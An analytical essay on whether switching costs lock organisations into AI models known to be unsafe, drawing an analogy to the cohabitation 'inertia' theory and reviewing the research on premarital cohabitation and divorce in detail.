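# Switching costs in deployed AI systems, and whether relationship inertia predicts lock-in to unsafe models

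## The question and the ideas it rests on

The theory of relationship inertia holds that moving in together makes a relationship harder to leave, and that many couples do so before they have decided on a future together, so some poor matches last longer than they otherwise would. Economists describe something similar in markets, where customers stay with a product because switching would cost too much. Both ideas bear on AI safety because organisations often build their work around AI models before they know much about how those models fail. A model may already be expensive to give up by the time it turns out to be unsafe.

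A couple might move in together after five months because one of them has to leave a flat. A year later both have doubts, but they have just renewed a joint lease that neither could afford alone, so they stay. Similarly, an insurance firm might use a language model to write its claims letters. Its staff have written several hundred prompts (the instructions the model works from), its claims software expects the model's output in a particular format, and the people who used to write the letters have moved to other jobs. An internal check then finds that about one letter in fifty cites an exclusion that isn't in the customer's policy. The managers agree that they would never have bought the model had they known, but rebuilding the process would take six months, so they keep using it.

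Both cases are invented. In each, somebody came to depend on a thing before judging it, and then kept it after deciding it was bad. The question is whether dependence that builds up before anyone has judged a system sound keeps that system in use after somebody has judged it unsafe.

This framing of the question excludes some cases that look similar from outside. An insurer that keeps its model because it never discovers the false exclusions would benefit from better testing. An insurer that knows about them but would buy the same model again, because every rival product is worse, needs a better product to exist. Lower switching costs would help neither firm, but they would help an insurer that knows about the false exclusions and has a better alternative, yet stays anyway.

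### The terms

The cohabitation effect is the finding that couples who lived together before marriage divorce more often, on average, than couples who did not. *What's the Plan?* (Stanley and Rhoades, 2023) reports that 50 to 65% of Americans think living together first improves a couple's chances. Inertia is one explanation for the effect. The main rival is selection, the idea that people who cohabit early already differ in ways that make divorce more likely. Stanley and Rhoades believe both contribute.

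A switching cost is what a user must spend or lose, beyond the new product's price, to move from one product to another. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces such costs to any investment that a buyer makes in one seller and would have to repeat with the next. Learning a software package is one example, and the insurer's several hundred prompts are another.

Lock-in is the state in which switching costs keep a user with a product that they would not choose afresh. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, remark that it is "seldom absolute". This matters for an unsafe model, since a bad enough fault should outweigh even large switching costs. Writers on AI also use the word in other senses. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses it for the irreversible entrenchment of a belief among people and AI systems that keep deferring to one another. Kim,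 Lee and colleagues, in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress*, use it for a reliance on AI so heavy that people lose their skills and cannot cope when the systems fail. Lost skills can add to switching costs, but a person can also lose a skill to a product that they would happily choose again.

An operator is an organisation that runs an AI system in its own work or product. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) makes the same distinction between developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the "deployers" that adapt their models for end users. Its examples of deployers' products include Cursor, a programming tool that combines models from several developers. Because of this split, the operator bears the switching costs, but only the developer can retrain the model.

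An unsafe model is a deployed model with a fault serious enough that an informed and impartial judge would not have deployed it. Telling policyholders that they have no cover when they do would probably qualify, but clumsy phrasing would not. The judge has to be an outsider because an operator that depends on a model has a reason to tolerate its faults, so a definition based on the operator's opinion would miss the cases this report examines.

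Finally, correction repairs or restricts a model that stays in use, while replacement takes it out of use. The insurer could correct its model by having software compare every letter with the policy text, or by requiring a person to sign each refusal. If that works, the firm has kept its supplier without keeping an unsafe model. We can therefore infer little from a low replacement rate alone about how many operators keep using models with serious faults. Some will have fixed the faults, but others will have added a filter that catches half the errors and stopped there, and the outside judge would still not approve their models.

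### Three levels of exit

"Leaving" an AI system can mean at least three things, and the insurer can illustrate them all.

1. Leaving a model version. The insurer moves from this year's version to the same developer's next one. The contract and most of the prompts survive, though somebody has to test the letters again.
2. Leaving a developer. The insurer takes its business to a competitor. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a move of this kind may require retraining and evaluating models, adapting core parts of an application, rebuilding engineering workflows and retraining staff, which may put off even well-resourced organisations.
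3. Ceasing to use AI for the task. The insurer gives the letters back to people. It then needs people who can write them, and *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) suggests why that could be hard. In its theoretical model, heavy delegation past a certain point multiplies errors and at the same time wears down people's ability to judge the output.

A claim about lock-in has to specify a level, partly because the costs differ so much between levels. Other papers use different categories and also find that dependence varies with what an organisation has tied itself to. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of dependence: on a software platform, on an infrastructure provider and, more recently, on the AI models an organisation uses to produce its software. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) compares firms that buy finished applications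 with firms that write their own with AI help. Firms that write their own still depend on an AI provider, but the paper argues that they are less locked in because several providers offer comparable models and the code stays portable.

The source of the fault matters at least as much as the switching cost. If the false exclusions came in with one version, the next version may fix them. If they come from the way the developer trains all its models, they will persist across versions until the insurer changes developer. If every language model on the market sometimes invents policy terms, changing developer won't help, and the insurer can remove the fault only by correcting the model or no longer using AI for the letters. The relevant switching cost is therefore that of the lowest-cost change that removes the fault. An operator could change versions every few months and appear free to switch,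 yet still be locked in to a fault that all the versions share.

Evidence about one level can easily be mistaken for evidence about another. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, whose developers do not publish them for others to run, handled roughly 80% of the text processed there. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (the units in which developers bill text), against $0.23 for open models, which reached about 90% of their performance. The paper takes this as a sign of switching costs, which it concludes slow customers down but are "not insurmountable". That interpretation is doubtful, since switching models on OpenRouter is technically fairly easy and customers may have thought the extra performance worth the price.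 Even if the paper is right, the figures concern the choice between one developer's models and another's. They don't show whether operators keep using old versions, or whether they could do without AI.

### Where the comparison comes from

The inertia theory came from family sociology, where researchers had asked since the 1970s how living together before marriage affects the marriage. For decades, American data showed that couples who lived together first were more likely to divorce, although most people expected them to be less likely to. Scott Stanley, Galena Rhoades and Howard Markman, of the University of Denver, proposed that sharing a home makes it harder to break up, so some people marry a partner they would otherwise have left. Stanley began giving talks on the idea in the late 1990s, and the group set it out in full in a 2006 paper, "Sliding vs. Deciding". That paper is listed first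 in Stanley's *Citations for Tests of the Inertia Hypothesis about the Timing of Cohabitation* (2018).

The comparison between relationships and products has run in both directions. In an article that Stanley came across, the technology writer Marguerite Reardon complained of feeling stuck with Apple. She wanted to look at other phones, but moving all her things to a new platform would be too much trouble. It reminded her of her mother's advice: "Never move in with a boyfriend before you're married." Stanley's blog post of 11 April 2012 reversed the comparison, using the phone to explain couples under the name "iNertia".

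Four days later the New York Times ran "The Downside of Cohabiting Before Marriage", an essay by the clinical psychologist Meg Jay. The Daily Beast's *The Case for Cohabitation* called it viral. Jay also applied market ideas to the household, and a commentary from the law firm Fox Rothschild, *cohabitation does not always lead to happy marriages* (2012), singled out her use of "consumer" concepts. Stanley noted in *Here We Go Again* (2012) that the essay stayed close to the Denver group's findings.

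In an objection to Jay that also matters for AI, a blogger named Jeff, of the site Cheap Talk, asked whether couples who marry before moving in together aren't just as locked in as couples who drift into sharing a flat. Stanley agreed that marriage usually ties people more tightly than cohabitation does. In Stanley's view, the difference is that people who marry choose the ties before taking them on, while people who drift into living together give up options before they have made a choice.

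The analogy with couples adds to the economics of switching costs only if it matters, for AI systems, whether an organisation chooses a model before coming to depend on it. Otherwise, it restates what economists already knew. Suppose one hospital tests a model for a year and then builds its records system around it, while another lets the same model spread from one department's free trial, and both end up equally dependent. Switching costs alone would make it equally hard for either to leave. The inertia theory predicts more trouble at the second hospital, because nobody there chose the model as fit for the work, so a bad match is more likely to have become entrenched.

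A search found no published work that applies the cohabitation theory to AI, though marketing and information-systems research could include some. The closest work on relationships is *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025), which treats a person's history with an AI as something built up over years and lost when they move to another system. The paper argues that when this history includes intimate disclosures, leaving is psychologically as well as practically harder. It offers this as a proposition for others to test, based on how much history has accumulated, and does not consider whether the person made a choice first.

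Burnat and Davidson's economic paper, *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), deals more directly with safety. They model a vendor that decides how much to spend on reducing harm, and an operator that adopts the system and then decides how closely to monitor it. When monitoring produces evidence of harm, the operator can recover a fraction δ of its exposure. Burnat and Davidson assume that a switching cost *s* shrinks this fraction to δ/(1 + *s*), because a customer who cannot credibly threaten to leave has less use for evidence. The operator therefore monitors less, and the vendor, now less likely to face a penalty, spends less on reducing harm. In their worked example, the probability of harm is 0.60 if the vendor does nothing, 0.27 when *s* is 1, and 0.37 when *s* is 9.

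The numbers in that example are illustrative and do not come from a real market. The operator in the model decides only once, at the start, whether to adopt the system, and never chooses between staying and leaving after a fault is discovered. Burnat and Davidson therefore give a reason to think that dependence makes systems less safe to begin with, but their model does not cover whether dependence also keeps a system in use once people know it is unsafe.

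Applying relationship inertia to AI is thus an analogy being tested, and figures about marriages are not evidence about software. The outcomes also differ, since the cohabitation effect counts marriages that ended, while the worry about AI concerns operators that stay. The part of the theory that might apply to AI concerns the period between moving in and the wedding, when a couple with doubts find it too hard to separate. Divorce statistics do not record that period directly.

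## How relationship inertia works

Stanley, Rhoades and Markman borrowed the word "inertia" from physics, where, as Stanley and Rhoades explain, it refers to the energy needed to move an object or change its direction. Their 2006 paper, "Sliding vs. Deciding", starts from a distinction between dedication and constraint. Dedication is a partner's wish to be in the relationship and to have a future in it. Constraint is anything that makes the relationship costly to leave, whether or not a partner wants to stay. The argument has four steps:

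1. Dedication and constraint are separate, so either can grow without the other.
2. Moving in together raises constraint at once.
3. Moving in does not by itself raise dedication.
4. Some poorly matched couples who would have parted while dating therefore stay together, and some of them marry.

### Dedication and constraint

Stanley and Markman first proposed the distinction between dedication and constraint in 1992. Johnson, Anderson and Aducci (2011), in *Understanding the Decision to Marry Versus Cohabit*, list what each term covered. A dedicated partner wants the relationship to last, gives it high priority, has a strong sense of being part of a couple, finds satisfaction in sacrificing for the other person and has little interest in anyone else. Constraints include joint possessions and money, social or religious pressure, the trouble of ending the relationship, and a lack of attractive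 alternatives.

That list of constraints is broad enough to cause confusion. Johnson and colleagues used a survey of 786 adults who were or had been married to sort reasons for marrying, instead of just living together, into dedication and constraint. Men who had ever cohabited had 32% higher odds of giving a dedication reason, which looks like the reverse of what inertia would predict. But if a religious motive counts as a constraint, as the 1992 list implies, the constraint group will include many devout people, who are less likely to have cohabited. The inertia theory covers only the constraints that come with a shared home.

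*Feeling Stuck* (Jamison and Beckmeyer, 2021) describes how Rhoades, Stanley and Markman later divided constraints into three kinds. Material constraints are tangible ties such as a joint lease, a shared debt or a pet. Perceived constraints include pressure from family and friends, the effort already put into the relationship, and the expected difficulty of ending it. Felt constraint is the sense of being stuck. A couple with a joint lease and a joint bank account have two material constraints, and if their parents keep asking about a wedding, they also have a perceived one. They may still not feel stuck as long as they are happy.

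These kinds don't all predict the same thing. In the research that Jamison and Beckmeyer review, people who feel constrained are more likely to break up, presumably because they are already unhappy. Couples with material ties are more likely to stay together. Stanley's September 2010 blog post describes two studies of unmarried couples in which a joint lease, a pet, a shared gym membership or payments on each other's credit cards all made a couple more likely to still be together later, however dedicated they were. In one of the studies, having a baby together made no difference. So the strength of a tie depends on how much it complicates leaving, which may have little to do with how important it seems. Complaints about feeling trapped are also a poor measure of inertia, since some of the most firmly tied couples won't complain.

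### What moving in changes

In a 2012 paper, Rhoades, Stanley and Markman studied how couples change when they move in together. According to Stanley's summary in *The Complex Risks Associated With Cohabitation*, an essay for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, constraints jumped at the move and then grew faster than before, while dedication levelled off. Satisfaction fell, negative communication rose sharply, and people thought they were less likely to marry. The analysis compared the same people before and after moving in, so the pattern can't simply reflect a difference between people who cohabit and people who don't. The comparison is weaker evidence that the move itself stopped dedication from growing, because dedication might also level off at about that stage in couples who live apart.

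People who move in together also care about each other. In *Maybe I Do*, another essay for the Institute for Family Studies, Stanley and Rhoades note that dedication tends to rise before a couple move in and then settles at a fairly modest level. They worry that constraint keeps rising after that.

Many couples also start living together without clearly deciding to. In a 2005 study, Wendy Manning and Pamela Smock found that this was true of just over half of the cohabiting couples they interviewed. For example, one partner stays over more and more often, then moves in when a lease runs out. Stanley and Rhoades call this "sliding" into a new stage of a relationship, and use "deciding" for choosing the stage before entering it. They prefer "slide" to the older term "drift" because drifting is always passive, whereas people sometimes slide on purpose, to avoid finding out where they stand.

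Jo Lindsay found something similar in interviews with 30 cohabiting Australians, published in 2000. Only one felt a need to discuss the relationship and make a clear decision about moving in. Lindsay noted that people often kept the move vague to leave themselves a way out. If the inertia theory is right, this doesn't work very well, because each shared bill makes leaving harder, whether or not the couple has discussed the future.

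### Why the order matters

The theory predicts different outcomes for two couples with the same lease terms, joint accounts and ties to each other's families if only one couple agreed to marry before moving in together.

The simplest reason is that an early decision screens out bad matches. Couples who have to decide whether to marry while they still live apart can say no more easily, and some do. Those who go on to share a home are better matched, on average, than couples who never faced the decision. The sociologist Norval Glenn called moving in before deciding "premature entanglement". According to Stanley, Glenn mainly worried that it cuts short a person's search for a better partner.

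Constraints such as a lease may also be a burden mainly to people who would like to leave. *Stuck on you*, a study of 1,294 adults in opposite-sex dating relationships, found that when dedication was lower, people with more material or perceived constraints reported more distress, more feelings of entrapment and more anxiety about being abandoned. This is a correlation, and distress could itself lower dedication.

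Stanley and Rhoades draw a third reason from older psychological research on commitment. People follow through more reliably on a choice they made explicitly and experienced as their own. In their phrase, "sticking feels different than stuck". On this account, making a decision helps even couples who choose to stay together, because they work harder at something they chose.

Screening applies fairly easily to organisations. A hospital, for example, can test a model for a year before committing to it. It is less clear that choosing a product makes an organisation better at working with it, and the choice might only make managers slower to admit a mistake.

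The decision helps only if both partners have made it. This is why Stanley and Rhoades treat engagement differently from "plans to marry". Two people can each believe they have plans to marry and mean different things by that, but engagement leaves little room for misunderstanding. In the University of Denver's *New DU Study Highlights Risks*, Rhoades says she wants couples to make a clear, mutual decision before they share a home, and even to announce it.

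### When one partner is less dedicated

Asymmetric commitment, in which one partner is much less dedicated than the other, is common. *A Longitudinal Investigation of Commitment Dynamics in Cohabiting Relationships* (2012) followed 120 cohabiting couples for eight months and found large differences in dedication in nearly half of them. Those couples got on less well, even compared with couples whose overall dedication was the same. The study also found some evidence that signing a lease or opening a joint account made a breakup less likely regardless of dedication, and the effect was stronger for women.

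Inertia matters because constraints bind both partners, including the one who has doubts. Suppose one person sees moving in as a step towards marriage and the other sees it as a way to halve the rent. If they had only been dating, the second person's doubts would probably have ended the relationship eventually. With a shared lease, they can go on for years without either discovering the misunderstanding. In *Sunk Costs and Sunken Hopes*, for the Institute for Family Studies, Stanley reports that asymmetric commitment before marriage was far more common among couples who had moved in before getting engaged, and that the gap persisted after the wedding.

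An early version of this finding helped start this line of research. Stanley and colleagues noticed that husbands who had lived with their wives before marriage were substantially less committed to them than husbands who had not. One possible explanation was that some of these men had married women they would have left if they had not been living together.

### Living together as a trial

Most people who favour living together before marriage think of it as a test, and the Denver researchers accept that it can work as one. In *How Moving in Together Makes It Harder to Know*, also for the Institute for Family Studies, Rhoades grants that a person may discover a partner's faults by living with them. But inertia may keep that person with a partner who fails the test.

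Rhoades quotes a woman who learned that her boyfriend had very different expectations from hers about working mothers. If they had lived apart, she writes, she would probably have left him that night. But she had a class the next day, dinner to clear up, and nowhere to go if the conversation went badly, so she said nothing and they went to sleep as usual. This happened again and again, because their living arrangements kept her from acting on what she knew.

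A trial of this kind therefore has two opposite effects, and an invented example can show how they combine. Suppose 100 couples are dating, 40 of them are badly matched, and the 60 well-matched couples will all marry either way. If 30 of the 40 bad matches break up while dating, 70 couples marry, and 10 of those marriages (14%) are bad matches. If all 100 couples instead move in together first, and only 20 of the bad matches then break up, 80 couples marry, and 20 of those marriages (25%) are bad matches.

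Living together could be an excellent test and still produce this result. Suppose 32 of the 40 badly matched couples notice the problem while dating, and 30 of those 32 separate. Even if living together revealed the problem to all 40, it would lead to more bad marriages than dating if fewer than 30 couples separated. The same arithmetic applies to a company that tries out software by building its daily work around it.

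We need data on real couples to know which effect is larger. In *Is Living Together All It's Cracked Up to Be?*, Stanley concludes that for most people the risks of moving in before engagement outweigh the potential benefits. That judgement is hard to check against Stanley and Rhoades's 2022 survey, which included only people who had married and so left out couples who saw problems while living together and separated before marrying.

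The balance is probably worst for people who move in mainly to test the relationship. Stanley and Rhoades suspect that most of them already have doubts, so moving in makes it harder to leave a partner they may need to leave. Stanley also points out that some people who do break up have spent two or three years with a partner they might otherwise have left after one.

Rhoades recommends testing a relationship in ways that create no ties, such as planning a day trip together, looking after someone's children or asking friends for an honest opinion. Couples can still separate easily after these tests, but the tests presumably reveal less, since a day trip won't show how a partner behaves when the rent is late.

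### The investment model

The psychologist Caryl Rusbult's investment model, first published in 1980, addresses why unhappy couples stay together. In the model, a person's commitment depends on their satisfaction with the relationship, the quality of their best alternative, and the size of the investments that would be lost or lose value if the relationship ended. *The Investment Model Scale* (Rusbult, Martz and Agnew, 1998) distinguishes direct investments, such as time and private disclosures, from indirect ones, such as mutual friends, children and shared possessions, which become attached to the relationship over time. High satisfaction, large investments and poor alternatives all make a person more dependent on the relationship, so large investments can keep someone in an unsatisfying one.

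Much of the investment model overlaps with the inertia theory. A joint lease, for example, is a constraint in the inertia theory and could count as an investment in Rusbult's model. But Rusbult defines commitment as an intention to persist and a feeling of attachment, and expects it to grow out of dependence. Stanley and Rhoades distinguish wanting to stay from how hard it is to leave, and expect moving in together to make leaving harder without increasing the wish to stay. In the investment model, an investment also counts the same whether a couple made it before or after deciding to marry, whereas the inertia theory's main prediction depends on that order.

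Rusbult's model adds that commitment can change how people judge their relationship, which the inertia theory mostly leaves out. Rusbult and colleagues cite evidence that committed people disparage attractive alternatives and see their own relationship as better than other people's. Stanley suggested something similar on the blog in 2009, citing an experiment in which people who had been given a mug wanted about $7 to part with it, while people without one would pay about $3. If couples overvalue what they already have in the same way, some of them will stay in a bad match that is hard to leave, but say they are happy and not feel that anything is holding them there.

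### Constraints and bad matches

Constraints can also help keep a good marriage together through a difficult year, and every long marriage accumulates them. Jamison and Beckmeyer studied interviews in which 14 people described 21 relationships they had felt stuck in. These relationships had often started well, and the couples had quickly acquired barriers to leaving, such as a shared home, a marriage or children, which then kept them together as satisfaction declined. People often left when they matured or became more aware of their alternatives. Jamison and Beckmeyer concluded that the same constraint can be harmful or harmless depending on the relationship.

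The theory is also not that moving in together turns good matches into bad ones. In the invented example, 40 of the 100 couples are badly matched from the beginning, and living together only changes how many of those 40 marry. Stanley writes that plenty of people who slide into living together do fine, often because they would have ended up with the same partner anyway.

Stanley and Rhoades separately argue that living together can strain a relationship. Couples who move in early have to sort out housework and money while still unsure whether they have a future, and Rhoades thinks disagreements about them are easier to handle once that question is settled. But a couple who quarrel more and then separate aren't an example of inertia, because nothing stopped them from leaving.

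## Whether inertia explains the cohabitation effect

Inertia can explain the cohabitation effect only if shared homes and shared money keep together couples who would otherwise part, including bad matches. Enough of those bad matches must then marry and divorce to produce the gap in divorce rates. The evidence is uneven across these claims, and the earlier ones could be true without the last. For instance, a lease might delay a breakup by a year, but if the couple still separated before getting engaged, inertia would have prolonged the relationship without affecting divorce statistics.

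### Whether constraints keep couples together

Rhoades, Stanley and Markman's *Should I stay or should I go?* (2010) tested whether four aspects of commitment (dedication and material, perceived and felt constraints) predicted breakups among 1,184 unmarried adults in relationships. The researchers had to measure dedication separately because more dedicated couples presumably take on more constraints, such as leases. According to Stanley and Rhoades's later summary, constraints other than feeling stuck made people more likely to stay, even after allowing for dedication.

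The same group's 2012 study of 1,294 people found that constraints jumped when couples moved in together. If constraints predict staying, that jump should make couples more likely to stay.

The main weakness is that leases were not randomly assigned. Two people might give identical answers to a questionnaire about dedication, but one might sign a two-year lease because they privately expect the relationship to last, while the other keeps a separate flat. The first would probably stay longer even if the lease had no effect.

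Ties such as children can be misleading evidence about inertia. Rosenfeld and Roesler (2020), in *Premarital Cohabitation and Marital Dissolution*, note that married couples with children at home are moderately less likely to divorce, which they suggest is because parents have more to lose. But in a rival analysis that they criticise, couples who already had children when they married had 47 to 57% higher odds of breaking up. Although children may well make a marriage harder to leave, couples who have them before the wedding also differ from couples who have them afterwards, and here that difference seems to outweigh any such effect.

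A German study raises a similar doubt about marriage, which is itself a strong constraint. *Cohabitation, Relationship Stability, Relationship Adjustment, and Children's Mental Health Over 10 Years* (Foran, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) followed 220 families with a preschool-age child. Half of the cohabiting parents separated within ten years, compared with 17% of the married parents. The cohabiting parents were also younger and poorer, and after adjustment for such differences, only the mother's rating of how well the couple communicated clearly predicted separation; marital status no longer did. The study was small enough that it could easily have missed a real effect of marriage, but the raw gap of 33 percentage points can't be taken as a measure of that effect.

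### Whether constraints keep people in bad relationships

Physical aggression is the closest parallel to an unsafe AI system, because it is a serious fault that the people involved already know about. *Aggression in Twentysomethings' Cohabiting, Dating, and Marriage Relationships*, an Institute for Family Studies essay by Stanley and Rhoades, describes a study they published with colleagues in 2010. The study followed 1,278 unmarried adults aged 18 to 34. Nearly half (48%) reported having done or suffered some pushing, hitting or worse during the relationship.

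Over the next two years, 37% of people who had reported aggression in the previous year broke up, compared with 27% of people who had reported none. Even so, 63% of the people who had reported aggression were still with their partner two years later.

Among people who reported recent aggression, the odds of staying together were 4.92 times as high for cohabiting couples as for dating couples. In a hypothetical case where half of the dating couples stayed together, this odds ratio would mean that about 83% of the cohabiting couples did.

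That is a large difference, and it remained after the researchers controlled for the quality and length of the relationship, dedication, children, and a range of constraints. If cohabiting couples stay because of constraints such as leases and joint accounts, the difference should shrink when couples with similar constraints are compared. Stanley and Rhoades acknowledge that one would expect this from their theory, and that living together remained a strong predictor anyway.

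One explanation is that the list of constraints omits something important, such as having nowhere else to sleep that night. That would support inertia. Another is that people who move in with an aggressive partner, or stay after the first incident, were already less inclined to leave, which would be selection. The study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Researchers outside the Denver group have found part of the same pattern. Manning, Longmore and Giordano (2018), in *Cohabitation and Intimate Partner Violence During Emerging Adulthood*, used a survey of 926 people in their twenties from a study based in Toledo, Ohio. Aggression was more common among cohabiting couples (31%) than among married (23%) or dating couples (18%). The cohabiting people at greatest risk were those with low commitment and high constraints, as the inertia theory would predict, and those who had lived with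 several partners. However, neither commitment nor constraints explained why cohabiting couples reported more aggression than married or dating couples.

Inertia could produce such a gap even if living together caused no aggression. Suppose 20 dating couples and 20 cohabiting couples become aggressive in the same year, and 10 of the dating couples but only 3 of the cohabiting couples then separate. A survey the following year would find 17 aggressive couples living together and 10 still dating. The Toledo figures come from a single wave of the survey, so they can't show whether this happened.

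In *Stuck on you*, less dedicated people felt more trapped if they had more constraints. This supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because the study measured how people felt, and people who feel trapped can still leave.

Many people do leave troubled relationships. *Relationship separation for young, at-risk couples* followed 158 couples for six years, and found that 80% were physically aggressive and 62% separated. Aggressive couples were more likely to separate, even after the researchers allowed for how satisfied the couples had been, how long they had been together and whether they had children. In Live Science's *Movin' In Causes Honey Problems*, Rhoades suggests that in marriages that end early, conflict eventually outweighs both the good parts of the relationship and the constraints. On this evidence, constraints probably make people put up with more trouble, but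 only up to a limit.

### Whether the timing of the move affects divorce

If inertia contributes to divorce, couples who move in together before deciding to marry should divorce more often than couples who decide first. Stanley and Rhoades tested this in their 2022 survey of 1,621 Americans aged 50 or under who first married between 2010 and 2019. They counted a marriage as over if the couple had divorced, been separated for more than a year, or separated and considered the marriage finished.

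| When the couple moved in together | Share of sample | Marriages ended | Marriages ended, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before engagement | 46% | 33% | 34% |
| After engagement | 20% | 23% | 21% |
| At marriage | 34% | 25% | 24% |

The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, so Stanley and Rhoades combined them, which gives their main comparison of 34% with 23%. The result barely changed when they controlled for sex, race, ethnicity, family and relationship history, and age, education and employment at the time of the wedding. This counts against the idea that those traits explain the result. The engaged group also didn't seem especially low-risk, since its members were at least as likely as those who moved in earlier to have had a child before the wedding.

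The result depends partly on how Stanley and Rhoades sorted the couples. Some people said they had been planning to marry when they moved in but weren't yet engaged, and Stanley and Rhoades counted them as having moved in before engagement. These people's marriages were 11 percentage points more likely to end than those of engaged couples, and only 4 points less likely than those of couples with no plans. In earlier work the researchers had sometimes grouped the planners with the engaged. They seem to have settled on the new division while exploring the data, which would make the test less convincing than if they had chosen the groups beforehand.

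Engagement may be a clearer signal than a plan. But if an agreed intention to marry protects couples, we would expect people who report one to do more than 4 points better than people who don't. Couples who get engaged early may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure.

The survey also asked people directly whether they had slid into living together or decided to. Of those who had lived with their spouse before marriage, 64% had slid into it, including those who had talked about it before it "just sort of happened". Of their marriages, 34% ended, compared with 21% for couples who had talked, planned and decided together. When Stanley and Rhoades added the controls, the gap fell from 13 points to 6 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). They conclude that most of the original gap reflects differences between the people who slid and those who decided, though they think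 the remaining 6 points are probably real.

For the comparison with AI, the question about sliding and deciding is more relevant than the one about engagement, and its result is weaker.

Memory could distort both results, because everyone in the survey was looking back, sometimes over more than a decade. Divorced people may be more inclined to say they never really chose to move in. People probably remember the date of an engagement more reliably than how they came to live together, which is another reason to trust the timing result more than the one about sliding.

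People's reasons for moving in together also predicted whether their marriages lasted. After controls, 40% of marriages ended among people who had moved in mainly because it made financial sense, 33% among those who wanted to test the relationship, and 23% among those who wanted more time together. Stanley and Rhoades suggest that people who move in for reasons outside the relationship are especially likely to tie themselves to someone before they know whether they want to stay.

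*Thinking about moving in together?* (2026), a longer study, supports a different explanation, concluding that people's reasons for moving in together reflect the quality the relationship already had. It followed 485 people who moved in with a partner, surveying them up to 11 times over five years. People who had wanted to test the relationship got on worse with their partners and were more likely to break up, while moving in for convenience predicted neither. But the differences in how well couples got on were already there when they moved in and didn't widen afterwards.

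This finding fits selection well, but it doesn't refute inertia, which doesn't require weak relationships to deteriorate faster. Testing inertia would mean comparing these couples with others who were equally unsure about their relationship but kept living apart, but everyone in this study had moved in together.

### The case for selection

People who cohabit before marriage have tended to be less religious and more willing to divorce if a marriage goes badly. On the strongest version of the selection argument, living together adds nothing to their existing risk of divorce.

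One way to test this is to see what happened as cohabitation became common. Rosenfeld and Roesler's *Cohabitation Experience and Cohabitation's Association with Marital Dissolution* (2018) combined data on 24,888 women in first marriages from six rounds of the National Survey of Family Growth, a large American government survey. Of the women who married in 1970, 11% had lived with their husbands first, compared with 70% of those who married in 2011. If cohabiting couples used to divorce more because they were unusual, the gap in divorce rates should have shrunk as they became the majority.

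In an average year, 4.7% of marriages that began with cohabitation broke up, compared with 3.5% of other marriages. After controls for age at marriage, education, race, children and family background, the odds of a breakup were 1.31 times as high for couples who had cohabited before marriage, and this ratio showed no clear trend over the decades. Most of the women in the sample were white, and the association was much weaker among black women.

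A constant gap is some evidence against selection but doesn't rule it out, because the unusual couples may now be those who don't live together before marriage. According to the National Center for Family & Marriage Research's *Trends in Cohabitation Prior to Marriage*, cohabitation preceded 80% of American marriages in 2020–2022. Many of the couples in the other 20% may have religious or moral objections to divorce, which could be enough to maintain the gap.

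Rosenfeld and Roesler also found that the effect reverses early in marriage. In the first year, couples who had lived together before marrying were slightly less likely to break up than those who had not (3.9% against 4.1%), and this advantage was clearer after adjusting for other differences. Their risk then rose, peaking between the second and fifth years, while the risk for other couples fell steadily. Rosenfeld and Roesler think that couples who lived together first have already learned how to share a home, and that the others catch up within about a year.

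Their results on earlier partners are the hardest for inertia to explain. When they accounted for women's earlier cohabitations with men they did not marry, the odds ratio for having lived with the husband fell to 1.19. Having one such earlier partner multiplied the odds of a breakup by 3.25, and having two or more multiplied them by 4.66. A lease shared with a former boyfriend can't keep a woman in a bad match with her husband, so inertia explains little of this part of the risk. Selection could explain it, or people who have been through one separation may find the next one easier. The 2022 survey only partly supports these results, finding a higher risk for people with two or more earlier partners but not for people with one.

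Other researchers question whether there is still an average gap to explain. Manning and Cohen (2012), in *Premarital Cohabitation and Marital Dissolution*, studied 1,483 men and 2,003 women who had married since 1996, and found no association between living together first and the breakup of the marriage. But among women who had cohabited, those who were engaged or had definite plans to marry before moving in were less likely to see the marriage end. The result for women is some of the best independent support for the inertia theory, although prior commitment made no difference among men.

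In the 2021 volume of the *Journal of Marriage and Family*, Wendy Manning, Pamela Smock and Arielle Kuperberg argued that the association had disappeared among recent marriages. Rosenfeld and Roesler replied that this was a "Recent Cohort Fallacy". Cohabitation will always look harmless in recent marriages, they argued, because researchers have observed only the early years, when couples who cohabited do comparatively well. When they grouped breakups by calendar year instead of by wedding year, the odds ratio for cohabitation was 1.31 for 1970–2004 and 1.32 for 2005–2016.

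Much of the disagreement was about which data to exclude. Manning, Smock and Kuperberg used only marriages from the ten years before each survey, since people may forget older cohabitations. Rosenfeld and Roesler answered that few people forget having lived with the person they married, and that the restriction removed 73% of the usable data. They could reproduce a statistically significant decline in the association only by also adopting several of their critics' other choices, such as dropping the 1988 survey and counting children only at the time of the wedding. In one of their own models, the association was shrinking so slowly that it would take about 159 years to disappear.

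Rosenfeld and Roesler seem to have the stronger argument about whether the gap persists. But this supports the inertia explanation less than it might appear to, because they don't test inertia in either paper, and they state in the 2018 paper that they make no attempt to isolate a cause.

### Age, and evidence from Europe

Kuperberg raises a separate objection in a 2014 brief for the Council on Contemporary Families, arguing that the risk of divorce comes from moving in together too young, especially before 23, whether or not the couple are married at the time. People who cohabit first are younger when they start living together than people who marry at the same age without cohabiting, so researchers who control for age at marriage are comparing people who moved in together at different ages.

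Suppose one woman moves in with a partner at 21 and marries him at 25, and another does both at 25. Most studies would treat the two as the same age. Kuperberg would instead compare the first woman with someone who moved in and married at 21. In a 2018 article for The Society Pages, Kuperberg reported that for the most recent marriages, this method links cohabitation to a lower risk of divorce, while controlling for age at marriage shows roughly no effect.

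Rosenfeld and Roesler published a response the following month, pointing to the higher risk they had found ten years into marriage. Stanley, writing for the Institute for Family Studies, agrees that age explains some of the risk but doubts that it explains all of it.

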